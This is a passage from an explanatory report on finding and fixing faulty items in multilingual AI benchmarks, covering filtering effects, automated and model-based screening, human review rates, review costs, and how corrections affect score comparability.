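For IndQA, OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed, which it says may put its models at a disadvantage against those of other companies. This kind of filter also tends to raise the share of faulty questions. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong reference answer, and that the models fail all of those and 30% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 50 faulty questions and 285 sound ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to about 15%. The experts reviewed each other's questions, which should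 have removed many faulty ones, but OpenAI does not report an error rate.

### Sending only suspect items to people

Reading everything is expensive, so many teams use software to choose what people read. The simplest checks look for missing parts and don't require knowledge of the language. Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026), in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, ran such checks on the DeepL translations mentioned earlier, which cover 20 languages. In HellaSwag, where a model picks the best ending for a passage, 327 of 10,042 items had an empty answer option in at least one language. The team also used scores from the xCOMET metric to decide which tests to review first. The metric gave longer texts lower scores, so reviewers who follow it will see many long items, whether or not those have more faults.

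A second approach compares the answers of many models, and *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) lists several versions of it. Models that do well on the rest of the test should usually do better on a sound question than weak models do. If the strong models fail a question and the weak ones pass it, the answer key may be wrong. This probably works less well in small languages, where even the strong models are often guessing.

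Language models can also judge the questions directly. In *Are Arabic Benchmarks Reliable?* (AlQadi, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2026), two models marked every item in a set of Arabic tests against ten yes-or-no criteria. Native speakers read an item only if either model gave it less than 7 out of 10 or the two disagreed widely. The team discarded 588 of about 52,200 items, or 1.1%. Some had no correct option, some had garbled text, and in one test about Arab culture the answer marked correct was sometimes a stereotype about a whole nation.

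*Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred family of language models, reports a different screen that removed 5.3% of 69,168 Arabic items. On one medical test, MedAraBench, it removed 18.2% of items, whereas AlQadi and colleagues had removed 0.7%. The teams may have set different standards, but a gap that wide makes it hard to trust either figure. The Jais screen is also known to miss faulty items that all its chosen models answer correctly.

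People have to read some of the accepted items to find out what a screen misses, and Nvidia and AI4Bharat did this. They had translated several English tests into Indian languages with language models. A model then judged each translation, and accepted 89.8% of them. Another step corrected the rest, after which the judge accepted about half of those. Native speakers read everything that still failed, plus a random fifth of what had passed. For every 1,000 items, their results imply roughly this:

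| Final verdict of the judge | Items | Faulty according to native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 947 | 255 (26.9%) |
| Rejected | 53 | 29 (54.8%) |

Items the judge rejected were twice as likely to be faulty, but the judge sent reviewers only about a tenth of the faulty items. Reviewers fixed the ones they saw, and on these figures around 200 of every 1,000 items in the released tests would still be faulty. The true number may be lower, because one description in the paper suggests that the random fifth came only from items that had needed correction, which would be worse than average.

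The reviewers' standards varied as well. They judged 95.9% of the Nepali items valid and 46.6% of the Tamil ones, yet edited 60.3% of the Nepali items. They often objected to English terms left untranslated, which some speakers would accept.

Letting models make the repairs unsupervised is riskier. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), three models rewrote flawed questions from TruthfulQA, an English test. The share of questions with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but an automatic checker found new flaws in 56–68% of the rewritten questions. Such checkers make many mistakes, so the exact rates are uncertain.

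### Hours, money and old scores

When researchers report what a review required, they most often report time. In the audit of web text, a rater needed less than two minutes for 100 lines of plain English or obvious junk, and up to two hours for good text in an unfamiliar language. Rating all 205 parts would therefore have taken at most 410 hours, or about eight per volunteer.

Checking a full benchmark takes far longer. Two hours per 100 lines is 1.2 minutes per line, the same time reviewers needed per utterance to check the Indian spelling lists. At that pace, one person could read the 2,009 public FLORES+ sentences in about 40 hours. For 200 languages, that is 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, and a second reviewer for each language would double it. The real figure is probably higher, because the Jinghpaw and Twi checkers were slow to get through the technical English.

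Figures for money spent are harder to find. Ali and colleagues paid two trained linguists per language at or above local professional rates, and had them translate from Portuguese because few were equally fluent in English. Kreutzer and colleagues, Abdulmumin and colleagues, and *Global PIQA* relied on volunteers. This costs less, but it favours languages that already have researchers among their speakers.

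Correcting a test also makes work for everyone who used the old version, because old and new scores are no longer comparable. A developer who reports a new model's score on the cleaned MILU next to a rival's score on the original gains about 1.5 points from the cleaning alone. The work needed to make scores comparable again depends on what the auditors changed. If they only deleted items, anyone who has the old answers can leave those items out and recalculate. If they corrected a reference translation, the old outputs need rescoring. If they reworded a question, every model has to answer it again, which may be impossible if a company has withdrawn the model. AlQadi and colleagues publish each model's answer to every item, so users of their leaderboard can at least recalculate scores themselves after deletions.
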